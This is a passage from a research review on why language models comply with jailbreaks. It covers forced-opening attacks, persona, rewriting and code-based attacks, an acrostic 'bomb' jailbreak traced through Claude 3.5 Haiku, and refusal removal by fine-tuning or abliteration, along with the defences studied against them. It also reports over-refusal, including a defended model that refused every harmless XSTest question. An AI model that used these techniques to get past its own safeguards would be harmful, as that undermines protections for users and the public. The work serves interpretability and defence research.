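Kwon used a short phrase of agreement with no harmful content of its own, then checked whether the model refused. The harm scores in this table range from 0 to 1 and come from a probe that reads the last token of the prompt.

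| Model | Refusals, plain request | Refusals, forced opening | Harm score, answered harmful requests | Harm score, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 | 0.048 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 | 0.044 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% | 0.907 | 0.122 |

The attack also worked on larger models, though less completely. Refusals fell from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters.

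The forced opening can't change these harm scores, so the finding is that they were already high. The models also answered requests they had not registered as mild.

Since nearly every request got an answer, this experiment can't show whether the strength of the harm signal matters. Kwon therefore tried a weaker opening on 70 harmful requests, of which Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 and answered 29. The refused requests tended to have higher harm scores, with an AUC of 0.63 at a middle layer and 0.72 at the best layer. Request length and the number of alarming words predicted the outcome no better than chance. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the harm signal still influences whether the model answers and that a strong enough opening outweighs it.

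### Restoring refusal during the answer

Kwon, the study's only author, ran most of the causal tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B and repeated the main ones on Phi-3-mini. About a third of the checks the paper lists on its results did not pass, and some of these overturned effects that had looked convincing.

One effect described in the first section partly held up. Adding the harm direction during an attacked answer restored more refusals than adding random vectors did on average. When Kwon computed the direction from one set of requests and tested it on another, it restored refusal on 42% of them, compared with 13% for random vectors, so the effect is not an artefact of using the same requests twice.

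Kwon tested which part of the answer matters by adding the direction to different parts of a span containing the forced opening and the next 18 tokens. Without any intervention, the model refused 3% of the requests.

| Where the harm direction was added | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Whole stretch | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole stretch, at half strength | 0% |

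The first half, which covers the opening and about seven tokens after it, was enough. An earlier version of this experiment was misleading because it included the forced opening when testing the whole answer but not when testing each half.

Adding the direction to the opening itself was essential. When Kwon added it only to the tokens that the model had written, the model refused at most 3% of the requests. When the intervention included the opening, it restored refusal on 86% of requests if the opening was very short, but on only 6% to 12% if it was long and specific.

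#### Transplanting the refusing state

The harm direction captures only one way in which hidden states can differ. Kwon next used the whole average difference between a model that is refusing and one that is complying:

v = (mean hidden state, plain request) − (mean hidden state, forced opening)

Both averages come from the early part of the answer, where the model is writing a refusal if the request is plain. Kwon computed v from 260 harmful requests and added it to the early part of the attacked answers to 100 other harmful requests. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 74% of these with v added, compared with 0% with a random vector of the same length. Phi-3-mini refused 69% with v and 2% with the random vector.

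This is much better evidence than Kwon's earlier experiment with replaced hidden states, because this time the control had almost no effect. The edit was also fairly selective, raising refusals of harmless requests with the same forced opening only from 12% to 18%.

Making the model refuse again by adding the vector v still doesn't show how the opening prevents refusal. The vector contains every average difference between writing a refusal and writing a harmful answer, including differences that come from the words themselves. Adding it can therefore restore refusal without reversing the process that prevented it.

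#### Cutting attention to the opening

A more direct test is to stop the model from using the forced opening as it writes. At each token, attention gives every earlier token i a weight that depends on its score sᵢ:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Kwon reduced the model's attention to the opening by adding ln(1 − λ) to the attention scores of its tokens, which multiplies each exp(sᵢ) by 1 − λ. Setting λ to 1 removes the opening from the calculation, and the weights on the other tokens grow so that they still add up to 1. Kwon applied this change only while the model wrote its own first few tokens. As a control, Kwon removed the same amount of attention from other tokens in the prompt.

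Cutting these links early in the answer raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% in the control. The 95% confidence interval for the effect over the control was 12 to 30 percentage points. Cutting the links later in the answer, or halving the early ones instead of removing them, had almost no effect. Phi-3-mini refused 25% of the time after the early cut and 1% in the control.

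The opening received only about 8% of the model's attention in this part of the answer, so a small share of attention has a large effect. But the model still didn't refuse most requests after the cut. The test also can't affect the first token the model writes, because the model predicts that token from the last token of the opening. The test is therefore better evidence of what keeps the harmful answer going than of what starts it.

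### The same collapse without safety training

Refusal returned when Kwon cut the attention links, which suggests that the opening had been suppressing a safety mechanism. The opening may also simply make a particular continuation more likely, as the start of any sentence does. Without that influence, the model writes something else, which for a model with safety training tends to be a refusal.

Kwon separated these explanations by making the same cut in base models. If the opening mainly works by suppressing something that safety training added, the cut should have little effect in a model without that training. These are the shares of answers with harmful content:

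| Model | No cut | Attention to the opening cut | Equal attention cut elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat version | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base version | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base version | 68% | 30% | 66% |

Harmful answers fell sharply in all three models. The drop was 33 percentage points in the chat version of the small model and 39 in its base version, so harmful answers can depend on the opening even without safety training. This control matters more than the others because, without it, the rise in refusals from 3% to 24% would look like the result of a safety mechanism no longer being suppressed.

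Another experiment supports this explanation. Kwon gave the chat model harmful requests but forced it to begin by agreeing to write a poem. The model hardly ever refused, yet none of its answers contained harmful instructions, compared with 47% under the usual attack. So agreement alone doesn't produce the harmful content. The opening shapes what the model writes next, which is harmful when the opening makes the harmful request the natural thing to answer.

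Results from the larger chat model, Qwen2.5-7B, also fit this explanation. Cutting early attention to the opening didn't increase its refusals, but none of its answers contained harmful instructions, compared with 23% in the control. The cut seems to prevent harmful continuations more generally than it restores refusal.

#### The part that safety training adds

Safety training does affect what replaces the harmful continuation. Kwon measured how much of the probability lost by that continuation went to words of refusal:

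share = (gain in probability of refusal words) / (loss in probability of the compliant continuation)

Refusal words gained a 0.24 share of what the compliant continuation lost in the chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and a 0.03 share in the base version. This eightfold difference makes the effect sound larger than it is, because the compliant continuation lost 5.6 percentage points in the chat model and 17 in the base model. Refusal words therefore gained about 1.3 points in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model. Safety training does seem to create a pull towards refusal, but it is small. Kwon couldn't determine whether the opening had been actively suppressing this pull or whether the model just defaults to refusing.

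Kwon considered whether the MLPs contain a safety mechanism that the opening suppresses, but gave up the idea after two tests. In the first, Kwon changed the MLPs' early outputs to resemble those for a plain request. Refusals in the chat model rose from 3% to 47%, which suggested a larger role for safety training. But this test has the same weakness as the transplant, since those outputs already contain information about a refusal in progress. In the second, Kwon changed only the part of the MLPs' input that came from attention to the opening. The compliant continuation became less likely in both the chat and base models, but refusal words became hardly any more likely in either.

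#### Base models can refuse too

Base models have some refusal mechanism that the opening could suppress, though the comparison assumes they have none. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, these refusals depended on the same refusal direction as in the chat versions. Arditi and colleagues also found that base models' hidden states align with the chat models' refusal direction on harmful requests but not on harmless ones. They suggest that safety training uses a direction that already exists.

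A weak tendency to refuse could therefore explain some of the collapse in Kwon's base models, but probably not much, because refusal words gained so little probability when the harmful continuation lost its support. Still, the base models are better evidence of what happens without safety training than of what happens without any refusal mechanism.

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* describes a more active process, in which continuation heads compete with safety heads. In its experiments, a phrase inviting the model to continue was much more effective after the end of the user's message than inside it. This fits Kwon's view that such attacks exploit ordinary continuation. However, the experiments covered only chat models, so they can't show whether the continuation heads behave differently in a model without safety training.

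The two accounts are compatible. The harm signal influenced the outcome when Kwon used a weak opening, so the request and the opening compete to some extent. Results from base models suggest that the opening's influence comes mostly from ordinary text prediction.

### Does refusal respond to harm or to alarming words?

*From Shallow to Deep* (2026) interprets shallow alignment differently, arguing that refusal depends on superficial word patterns at the start of the answer rather than a deep understanding of malicious intent, and that models fail to recognise the threat once they are past that point. Kwon tested whether refusal of plain requests depends on harm or only on alarming words, which is a separate question from whether a model recognises harm while it writes.

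Kwon sorted requests by whether they were harmful and whether they sounded alarming, using 120 of each kind. The harmful requests all came from AdvBench, and Kwon divided them with a fixed list of alarming words. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all the harmful requests, and average harm scores were almost identical with and without such words (0.983 and 0.982).

Kwon repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B because a small effect of wording can't be detected in a model that refuses every harmful request. SmolLM2 refused 66% of harmful requests with alarming words and 59% of those without, but only 12% of harmless requests that sounded alarming. Wording made some difference, but harm mattered far more. Among harmless requests, Qwen refused alarming ones much more often than ordinary ones, but this gap probably overstates the effect of wording because the two groups came from different datasets.

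This test led Kwon to withdraw the conclusion that refusal responds to a feature separate from harm. Kwon had based that conclusion on a refusal direction that came from XSTest and partly represented alarming language.

Kwon then looked for a refusal direction by comparing refused and answered requests among the 70 harmful requests with the weak opening. This comparison was fairer because all the requests were harmful and had the same opening, so harm alone couldn't separate the two groups. The best single direction, found by searching every layer and several token positions, predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.73. A probe that could combine all the dimensions of the hidden state reached about 0.85. Adding a direction computed from this comparison restored refusal on at most 7% of requests.

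In Qwen2.5-1.5B, information about whether the model will answer a harmful request seems to be spread over several directions. The same was true of the other Qwen models Kwon tested, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, but not of SmolLM2-1.7B, where a single direction did as well as the full probe. Arditi and colleagues found that removing one direction stops most refusals. The two findings are compatible because Arditi's direction may combine harmfulness with refusal, whereas Kwon was looking for what distinguishes harmful requests that a model refuses from those it answers.

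## Does the model recognise the harm while it writes the answer?

As a model writes an answer, each new token can attend to all the earlier ones, including those in the answer itself. The model may therefore recognise harm in its answer even if an attack disguised that harm in the prompt. For instance, if a request is written as program code, the model may treat it as harmless until its own text spells out what the user wanted.

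Jailbroken models sometimes add disclaimers after harmful content. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) describes such cases and argues that the models recognise the harm throughout, but that their tendency to produce fluent text suppresses any reaction. The disclaimers are weak evidence of this. Dangerous instructions in ordinary text often come with warnings, so a model may just be reproducing that pattern, and a warning at the end doesn't show when the model detected the harm.

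### Directions built from answers

Chua and colleagues looked for the harm signal in hidden states instead. They collected three kinds of text from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B: refusals of harmful requests, harmful answers, and ordinary answers to harmless requests. The models normally refuse harmful requests, so the researchers ablated the refusal direction to get harmful answers. They averaged the hidden states over the first 32 tokens of each answer, then over each group:

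answer harmfulness = (mean, harmful answers) − (mean, ordinary answers)

answer refusal = (mean, refusals) − (mean, harmful answers)

They scaled both directions to length 1. In the first line, the model complies on both sides, so refusal should cancel out. In the second line, both groups respond to harmful requests, so the harmfulness of the request should cancel out, but the harmfulness of the response doesn't because a refusal contains no harmful instructions.

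In Llama, these two directions and their counterparts from the prompt were all similar at layer 12. By layer 27, near the end of the network, the two harmfulness directions were still similar to each other, as were the two refusal directions, but harmfulness and refusal had largely diverged. Within the answer, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions fell from 0.45 to 0.27.

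In Qwen, the similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions from the answer rose over the same layers, from 0.42 to 0.69, so measuring both during an answer comes close to measuring the same thing twice. These directions also had little in common with those from the prompt, with similarities of about 0.3 at layer 27.

### Three attacks, before and during the answer

The first section described where three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B fall before the answer begins. This table adds what Chua and colleagues found during the answer, with all the readings taken at layer 27:

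| Input | Harmfulness, prompt | Refusal, prompt | Both signals, answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active | Strong |
| Persona attack | Active | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewriting attack | Below harmless requests | Active | Strong |
| Code-based attack | Close to harmless requests | Close to harmless requests | Weaker |

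Llama represented requests from the rewriting attack as less harmful than harmless requests, yet its answers to them looked like ordinary harmful text. Answers to the code-based attack also differed from harmless answers, but they didn't cluster with the harmful ones. On average, they pointed away from refusal in Llama's late layers.

An important weakness of the readings for the answer is that Chua and colleagues plotted each group at the token where its signal peaked. They did this because different attacks produce the signals at different points. A peak shows that a signal appears somewhere in the stretch they measured, but not whether it appears at the second token or the thirtieth, or whether the harmfulness and refusal signals appear together.

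The attacks also differed less clearly in Qwen2.5-7B, where the persona and rewriting attacks left moderate to high readings on both directions at the prompt, and only the code-based attack looked harmless. Even in Llama-3.1-8B, Yeo and colleagues found that successful rewording barely weakened the harm features. They used different requests and a different measure, so both results can be right, but it is too broad to conclude that rewriting hides the harm.

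### Is the late refusal signal a refusal?

Chua and colleagues conclude that refusal activates while the model answers the persona and rewriting attacks, but too late to change what it writes. This conclusion depends on the signal being a refusal, which is worth checking before considering its timing.

Suppose ordinary answers average (0, 0), harmful answers (4, 0) and refusals (7, 4). The harmfulness direction runs from ordinary to harmful answers and is (1, 0) after scaling to unit length. The refusal direction runs from harmful answers to refusals and is (0.6, 0.8) after the same scaling. The cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.6. Ordinary answers project onto the refusal direction at 0, harmful answers at 2.4 and refusals at 7.4, so harmful answers score well above ordinary ones on "refusal" even though the model isn't refusing.

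In general, the average harmful answer exceeds the average ordinary answer along the refusal direction by the distance between the two groups multiplied by the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions. That similarity is 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, so some of the late refusal signal, and perhaps most of it in Qwen, could come from harmfulness. A better comparison would be with actual refusals, which by construction lie further along the refusal direction.

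*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports similar evidence from diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. A classifier that reads the answer positions gave harmful compliance a median score of 0.998 and refusals of harmless requests a median of 0.008. If it had mainly detected refusal, the refusals should have scored higher. A tenth of them still scored above 0.917, so refusal seems to contribute to the score in some cases.

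Chua and colleagues obtained the harmful answers by ablating the original refusal direction. They say they used ablation only to get the text, and that the directions they found describe the answers rather than the ablated direction. But if they recorded the hidden states while the ablation was active, the harmful group's states would lack the original refusal direction. Subtracting those states from the refusals' states would then leave that direction in "answer refusal", and the resemblance between the refusal directions at the prompt and in the answer would partly result from the method.

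Even if they ran the text through an intact model, that model wouldn't have written it unaided. The harmful example they print begins by agreeing and restating the request, while the harmless one goes straight into the subject. With only 32 tokens per answer, such openings could account for a good part of both directions. Rebuilding the directions using answers from real attacks would show how much the openings contribute.

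#### Why an active refusal signal can fail

Under the rewriting attack, the refusal signal was active at the prompt, but Llama answered anyway. The simplest explanation is that the signal was stronger than for harmless requests but too weak to trigger a refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found that several directions contribute to refusal, so a moderate value on one of them may not be enough if the others are low.

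The signal may also reflect the style of the prompt. Chua and colleagues suggest that rewriting makes a harmful request resemble educational or safety-minded text, which would explain why its measured harmfulness falls below that of harmless requests. They computed the refusal direction from plain harmful and harmless requests, so it could respond to cautious or serious wording that has little to do with an impending refusal. Adding more of the refusal direction to rewritten prompts would help decide between these explanations. If the signal is real but weak, a small addition should make the model refuse.

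A third possibility is that the model initially leans towards refusing but then complies. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found that, after harmful fine-tuning, a model could produce a harmful continuation despite a strong initial preference for refusal. That preference still mattered, because steering against it raised attack success from about 10% to 63%. However, fine-tuning changes the weights, so a jailbreak that only rewrites the prompt may work differently.

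### What would show that refusal comes too late?

Chua and colleagues measured the late refusal signal but did not change its timing, which would be necessary to show that timing is the problem. If it is, adding the signal before the first word of the answer should make the model refuse, while adding the same amount where the signal normally peaks should do little. Adding random vectors of the same length would control for disruption, and testing harmless requests in the same attack text would show whether the edit makes the model refuse everything.

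The closest experiment is Kwon's on forced openings, where adding the harm direction restored refusal early in the answer but hardly at all later. Qwen2.5-1.5B also refused fewer harmless requests when Kwon added the direction only at answer positions (12%) than when the edit covered the prompt as well (40%).

Zhang and colleagues provide evidence against a strict cutoff after which a model can no longer refuse. They paused a harmful answer, inserted the chat-template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, and let the model continue for up to 20 tokens. Most models with good safety training then refused more than 95% of the time, even deep into an answer. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly failed to refuse without these tokens, but with them it refused more than 95% of requests even after 500 tokens of harmful text.

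The inserted tokens also made the harm easier to detect. A linear probe on the hidden states of these tokens distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the inserted tokens separated the two kinds of conversation better as the answer grew longer, while the last token of the answer separated them less well. This is consistent with the signal that Chua and colleagues found in ordinary answer tokens, because they averaged over 32 tokens, and an average can contain a pattern that is hard to find in any one token.

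So a model can still refuse hundreds of tokens into a harmful answer if inserted tokens make it seem that a new turn is starting. "Too late" is therefore misleading, at least for these attacks. The model has the evidence it needs to refuse, but it has learned to act on that evidence mainly at the start of a turn. However, the inserted tokens also change the task from continuing a text to responding to one. The test therefore shows that the model can recover, but it doesn't show that a refusal signal was already present and outweighed by the tendency to continue the text.

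*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism, Shared Across Harm Types* (2026) reports that removing a selected set of weights sharply reduced harmful answers but left models largely able to detect harm and explain it. If writing harmful text and understanding it depend on partly separate weights, a model could recognise that an answer is harmful and still write it.

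### A jailbreak traced through Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025 Anthropic's interpretability team traced one jailbreak through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. They used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributed to a given output token. In the attack, the user hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words and asked how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word, gave a sentence of general information about making a bomb, and then declined to go into detail.

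The graph suggests that Haiku spelled the hidden word without first representing its meaning. Separate features extracted separate letters, and each pushed the output towards its own part of the word, but nothing combined the letters into the concept of a bomb. Haiku therefore could not detect the harmful topic until it had written the word.

Writing the word wasn't enough for Haiku to recognise the harm either. Features for bombs became active, but the two most plausible features for harmful requests reached only about 30% and 10% of their strength on a direct request. Haiku had not yet combined the topic, which came from its own answer, with the instruction to make something, which came from the prompt. It combined them when it began its explanation by restating the task, and features for making a bomb then rose to about 80% of their strength on the direct request.

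The researchers tested this by activating one of those features earlier, on the word itself, at ten times its later strength. This activated the features for harmful requests and could make Haiku refuse immediately. Activating more general bomb features raised the probability of refusal to at most 6%. The experiment is close to the one needed to test Chua and colleagues' account, since it moves a signal from a later token to an earlier one and changes the outcome. However, the late signal here was recognition of the harmful request, which led to refusal.

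#### Waiting for the end of the sentence

After restating the task, Haiku had only about a 5% chance of switching to a refusal at the next word. One word later, it switched to one in about 30% of completions, but after naming a first ingredient it almost always continued to the end of the sentence or clause. It refused at the start of the next sentence, where features for a new sentence combined with features for harmful requests.

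*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in other models, where harmful content mostly came before the end of a sentence and refusals mostly came after it. When the experimenters discouraged the model from ending the sentence, the refusal came later.

The role of the new-sentence features is less clear than the pattern. Haiku refused directly when Anthropic's researchers switched these features off and held attention fixed, but it kept complying when they let attention change as well. How attention moves information must therefore matter, and attribution graphs don't capture that.

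The opening words of a refusal also shape what follows. Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, examined a failed version of the attack that only spaced out the letters of the word. Haiku refused, but its features for making a bomb played no visible part. When the researchers changed the request to ask how to detect a bomb, which is harmless, Haiku still refused and wrongly implied that the user wanted to make one. The graph suggests that the refusal's opening words required some forbidden activity to complete the sentence, and making a bomb was a plausible one. After the researchers suppressed the refusal features, the sentence mentioned bomb detection instead.

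Chen and Lindsey present these results as preliminary, and the graph doesn't explain why Haiku refused in the first place. Both traces also use variants of one attack, and Haiku often refused the original when its wording changed slightly. The traces show in unusual detail that late recognition can happen, but not how often it explains a successful jailbreak.

### Does reasoning before the answer help?

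A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, so it can combine scattered clues before committing to a response. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studied four open models and found that the decision to refuse could come at any point in the reasoning. In some cases, changing the opening sentence of the reasoning to one with a similar meaning switched the outcome between refusal and compliance. A measurement taken just before the reasoning starts can't capture a decision made during it.

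Reasoning often doesn't stop a model from complying. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-14B still gave harmful answers to 91.1% of AdvBench requests and 87.9% of HarmBench requests under Chowdhury and colleagues' roleplay attacks.

Models also seem to act less reliably on harm they have to infer. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) gave models harmful requests word for word or as scattered pieces of information. Without any filler text, the models fulfilled none of the explicit requests but 40% to 48% of those they had to piece together. A model can't fulfil a request it hasn't worked out, so in those cases it had found the harmful goal and pursued it. This resembles Haiku's behaviour, but the study measured only answers, so it can't show whether a harm signal was active inside the models.

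### Training the two signals to rise together

If a model recognises harm without refusing, training might make refusal follow. HARC, the method of Chua and colleagues, adds a penalty whenever a harmful request produces too little of either signal. With p as the cosine similarity between a hidden state and the relevant direction, the penalty is

max(0, 0.5 − p for harmfulness) + max(0, 0.5 − p for refusal)

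A persona attack with 0.6 on harmfulness and 0.1 on refusal would incur no penalty for harmfulness and 0.4 for refusal, so training would push only refusal upwards. For harmless requests, the penalty instead applies to any positive reading. HARC also applies this rule to the average of the first 32 answer tokens, trains the model to write refusals, and penalises changes to its behaviour on harmless requests. The researchers call this coupling, but the formula raises the two signals separately, without making either depend on the other.

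The table shows the results before and after training. The attack figures are average harmfulness ratings from an automated grader, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so 0.47 doesn't mean that 47% of attacks succeeded.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting attack | 0.470 → 0.060 | 0.748 → 0.140 |
| Persuasion attack | 0.655 → 0.010 | 0.728 → 0.040 |
| Nested-story attack | 0.245 → 0.010 | 0.637 → 0.010 |
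| Code-based attack | 0.350 → 0.290 | 0.417 → 0.340 |
| Harmless XSTest questions refused | 10.9% → 3.5% | 9.1% → 2.6% |
| Average capability score | 0.668 → 0.670 | 0.714 → 0.717 |

Few defences lower attack scores this much without making the model refuse more harmless questions. RepBend, a rival method that also changes hidden states, cut Qwen's average attack score to 0.019, but the model then refused every XSTest question. HARC also worked on larger models, cutting the average attack score from 0.618 to 0.064 in Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 in Qwen2.5-72B. Both models refused somewhat more harmless requests, and on a second test of over-refusal, Qwen2.5-72B's rate rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

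Much of the improvement doesn't come from the two directions. When Chua and colleagues trained models only to write refusals and to respond to harmless requests as before, they got about 70% of HARC's reduction in Llama-3.1-8B and half of it in Qwen2.5-7B, across three of the attacks.

The code-based attack is a sharper test of whether late recognition is useful, because its harm signal appears only during the answer. Training on the answer directions should therefore help more than training on the prompt directions. It did in Llama, where the answer directions scored 0.220 and the prompt directions 0.270 (lower is better), but in Qwen they scored 0.330 and 0.270. These are single training runs scored on 100 requests, so the differences may be noise, but they give little support to the idea that a defence needs the signal from the answer to stop this attack.

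After the full training, answers to the code-based attack still lay close to harmless ones in both models. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC can only strengthen a harm signal that already exists. They didn't test attackers who know how HARC works. Retraining the defended Llama-3.1-8B on about 160 harmful examples undid the defence.

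## Do models retrained or edited to comply fail in the same way?

Anyone who can download a model can change its weights so that it complies with harmful requests without an attack in the prompt. In most of the comparisons so far, the attacked and refused prompts differ in wording. Researchers can instead give a retrained model and its original the same prompt, so any difference between their hidden states comes from the weights. They can also make a model comply in several ways, match the resulting versions for harmfulness, and check whether the internal changes match too.

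A harm signal that survives retraining or editing is also more informative than one that survives a suffix or a forced opening, because new weights can change the hidden states of the request itself, which text added after the request can't do.

Three kinds of change matter here. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning has the model generate its own answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Removing the refusal direction, often called abliteration, edits the weights so that no layer can add to the model's activations along that direction.

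### Equally harmful models can differ inside

Kabir and Tiganj compared all three methods in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, published in April 2026. GPT-4o mini rated the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5, and all three brought the ratings close to 5.

Kabir and Tiganj then had the models judge harmful requests instead of answering them. Each model rated how far a request violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer was to contain usable harmful guidance. The researchers read these ratings from the probabilities of the possible replies, so they could still score a model that formatted its reply badly. After reinforcement learning, the models judged requests much as the originals did, but after supervised fine-tuning, those judgements largely collapsed.

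The models also responded differently to a prompt that told them to consider, before answering, whether the request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse. In the models trained with reinforcement learning, the prompt lowered the average harmfulness rating from 4.99 to 1.53 for Qwen and from 4.98 to 2.56 for Llama. In the models trained with supervised fine-tuning, the rating fell only from 4.54 to 4.29 for Qwen and from 4.83 to 4.78 for Llama. In the models with the refusal direction removed, the effect was intermediate, with a moderate drop for Qwen and a larger one for Llama.

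So the models trained by reinforcement learning can still tell that a request is harmful, and they act on that judgment when prompted to. It's less clear what the fine-tuned models have lost, because both tests require the model to follow an unusual instruction, and supervised fine-tuning also caused the broadest loss of general capability. A model that has become worse at following instructions could fail both tests while still representing the harm internally.

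#### Similarity and repair

Kabir and Tiganj also compared the hidden states of each changed model with those of its original. One of their two measures, representational similarity analysis, computes the distance between the hidden states of every pair of prompts in each model. The models score as similar if the same prompts are close together in both, even if the hidden states themselves have moved.

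They then tried to repair the models. They measured how strongly the original model's hidden state lay along its refusal direction u for a given prompt, and moved the changed model's state towards that value:

h′ = h + λ(a − b)u

Here a is the original model's projection onto u, b is the changed model's, and λ sets the strength. If a is 6 and b is 1, setting λ to 1 adds 5u and restores the original value, while setting it to 2 overshoots. Components at right angles to u don't change.

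| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the original model | Lowest | Highest | Varies by model |
| Harmful–harmless gap along the refusal direction | Smaller than after reinforcement learning | Largest | Almost gone |
| Effect of restoring the direction | Essentially none | Partial return of refusal | Strong return of refusal |
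| General capability | Broadest loss | Mostly kept | Mostly kept |

Two of the results for the edited models are nearly guaranteed, because removing a direction leaves almost nothing along it and putting it back mostly cancels the edit. Comparing the two kinds of training is more informative, because neither targets the refusal direction. Restoring that direction partly repaired one kind of model and had no effect on the other.

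Kabir and Tiganj did not repeat the training with different random seeds or match the training settings across methods, so supervised fine-tuning may have caused more drift because it changed these particular models more, rather than because of how it works. The similarity measures show that hidden states have been rearranged, but not which part of the rearrangement makes the model comply.

#### Another result for reinforcement learning

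Microsoft's *GRP-Obliteration* (2026), a different reinforcement learning method, had a worse effect on the model's judgement of harm. Gemma3-12B rated the harmfulness of 100 prompts on a scale from 0 to 9, and its average rating fell from 7.97 before the training to 5.96 afterwards. The retrained model's set of refusal-related directions only partly overlapped with the original set.

A rating of 5.96 still indicates considerable harm, so the model could still tell harmful from harmless. But reinforcement learning can evidently change a model's judgement, and the effect probably depends on the model and on what the training rewards.

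### Does fine-tuning erase the recognition of harm?

Kabir and Tiganj attribute the fine-tuned models' failures to a lost internal representation of harm, but probe results conflict with this explanation. Zhao and colleagues had already found that the harm signal at the request barely changed after fine-tuning on harmful examples, and a much larger study has since found the same for fine-tuning on harmless ones.

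Fine-tuning on data unrelated to harm can weaken refusal. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 versions, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

The researchers trained probes on each original model to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. A newly trained probe would only show that the information was still somewhere in the model. An unchanged probe tests whether it is still in the same place. They measured the separation between the two groups as

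d′ = (mean score, harmful − mean score, harmless) / spread of scores within the groups

and divided the result by the original model's d′. A value of 1 means that fine-tuning left the separation unchanged.

At the last request token, this value stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including one version of Ministral-8B that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last answer-start token, its median was 0.87 in models that had kept their refusals and 0.38 in those whose refusals had weakened.

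This drop occurred because the harmful requests moved towards the harmless ones, which stayed where they were. In models with weakened refusal, the gap between the two averages typically shrank to 0.53 of its original size, while the spread grew by a factor of 1.30. For example, averages of 10 and 0 with a spread of 2 give a d′ of 5. After these changes, the averages would be 5.3 and 0 with a spread of 2.6, giving a d′ of about 2.

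The same pattern appeared among requests to a single model. On a scale where the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones average 1, the requests that a fine-tuned model answered typically scored 0.39 at the start of the answer, and those it refused scored 0.62. At the request itself, the answered ones still scored 0.95. The original model's scores were poor predictors of which requests the fine-tuned model would answer, so fine-tuning didn't just make it answer requests that were already borderline.

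Some of the change at the answer start is unrelated to harm. Cao and colleagues ran the same test with a probe for whether a request was long or short. Its separation also fell at the answer start, to 0.72 in models that had kept their refusals and 0.58 in models whose refusals had weakened. In the second group, the harm probe's separation fell much more than the length probe's, so general disruption doesn't explain the whole drop.

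The near-perfect result at the request depends partly on the choice of prompts. With requests from sources the probes had not been trained on, the separation in models with weakened refusal fell to 0.84 of its original value at the request and 0.46 at the start of the answer. Cao and colleagues did not intervene on either signal, so the study can't show whether the change at the start of the answer causes the harmful answers.

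#### Training on harmful examples

Fine-tuning on harmful answers is closer to what Kabir and Tiganj did, and the evidence on it is more mixed. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) retrained six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters until they almost never refused. Probes from the original models still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, with AUCs from 0.750 to 0.995.

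However, the probes' original cut-off between harmful and harmless prompts classified no more than 60% of them correctly in 49 of 72 tests, because the scores of both groups had shifted. A monitor that kept this cut-off could therefore fail even though the model still distinguished the two groups.

If a model still separates the prompts internally after retraining or editing, that is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Lee and colleagues found that base models, which had no safety training, separated the same prompts almost as well as the chat models, with AUCs of 0.907 to 0.944 compared with 0.946 to 0.976. A classifier that only counted words reached about 0.84. Much of what the probes detect may be a distinction that the model learned from ordinary text and that safety training then connected to refusal.

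The harm signal can also change direction. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* found that harmful fine-tuning turned the harmfulness direction by 54.4° on average in models that write code. The cosine of that angle is about 0.58, so a probe along the old direction would still pick up part of the signal but miss much of it. The same training reduced the models' probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07.

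These findings are compatible with the collapse in judgement that Kabir and Tiganj observed. A probe detects information in the model's hidden states, but the judgement test depends on the model being able to report it. Fine-tuning could damage the model's ability to use that information without removing it.

### Can a fine-tuned model still refuse?

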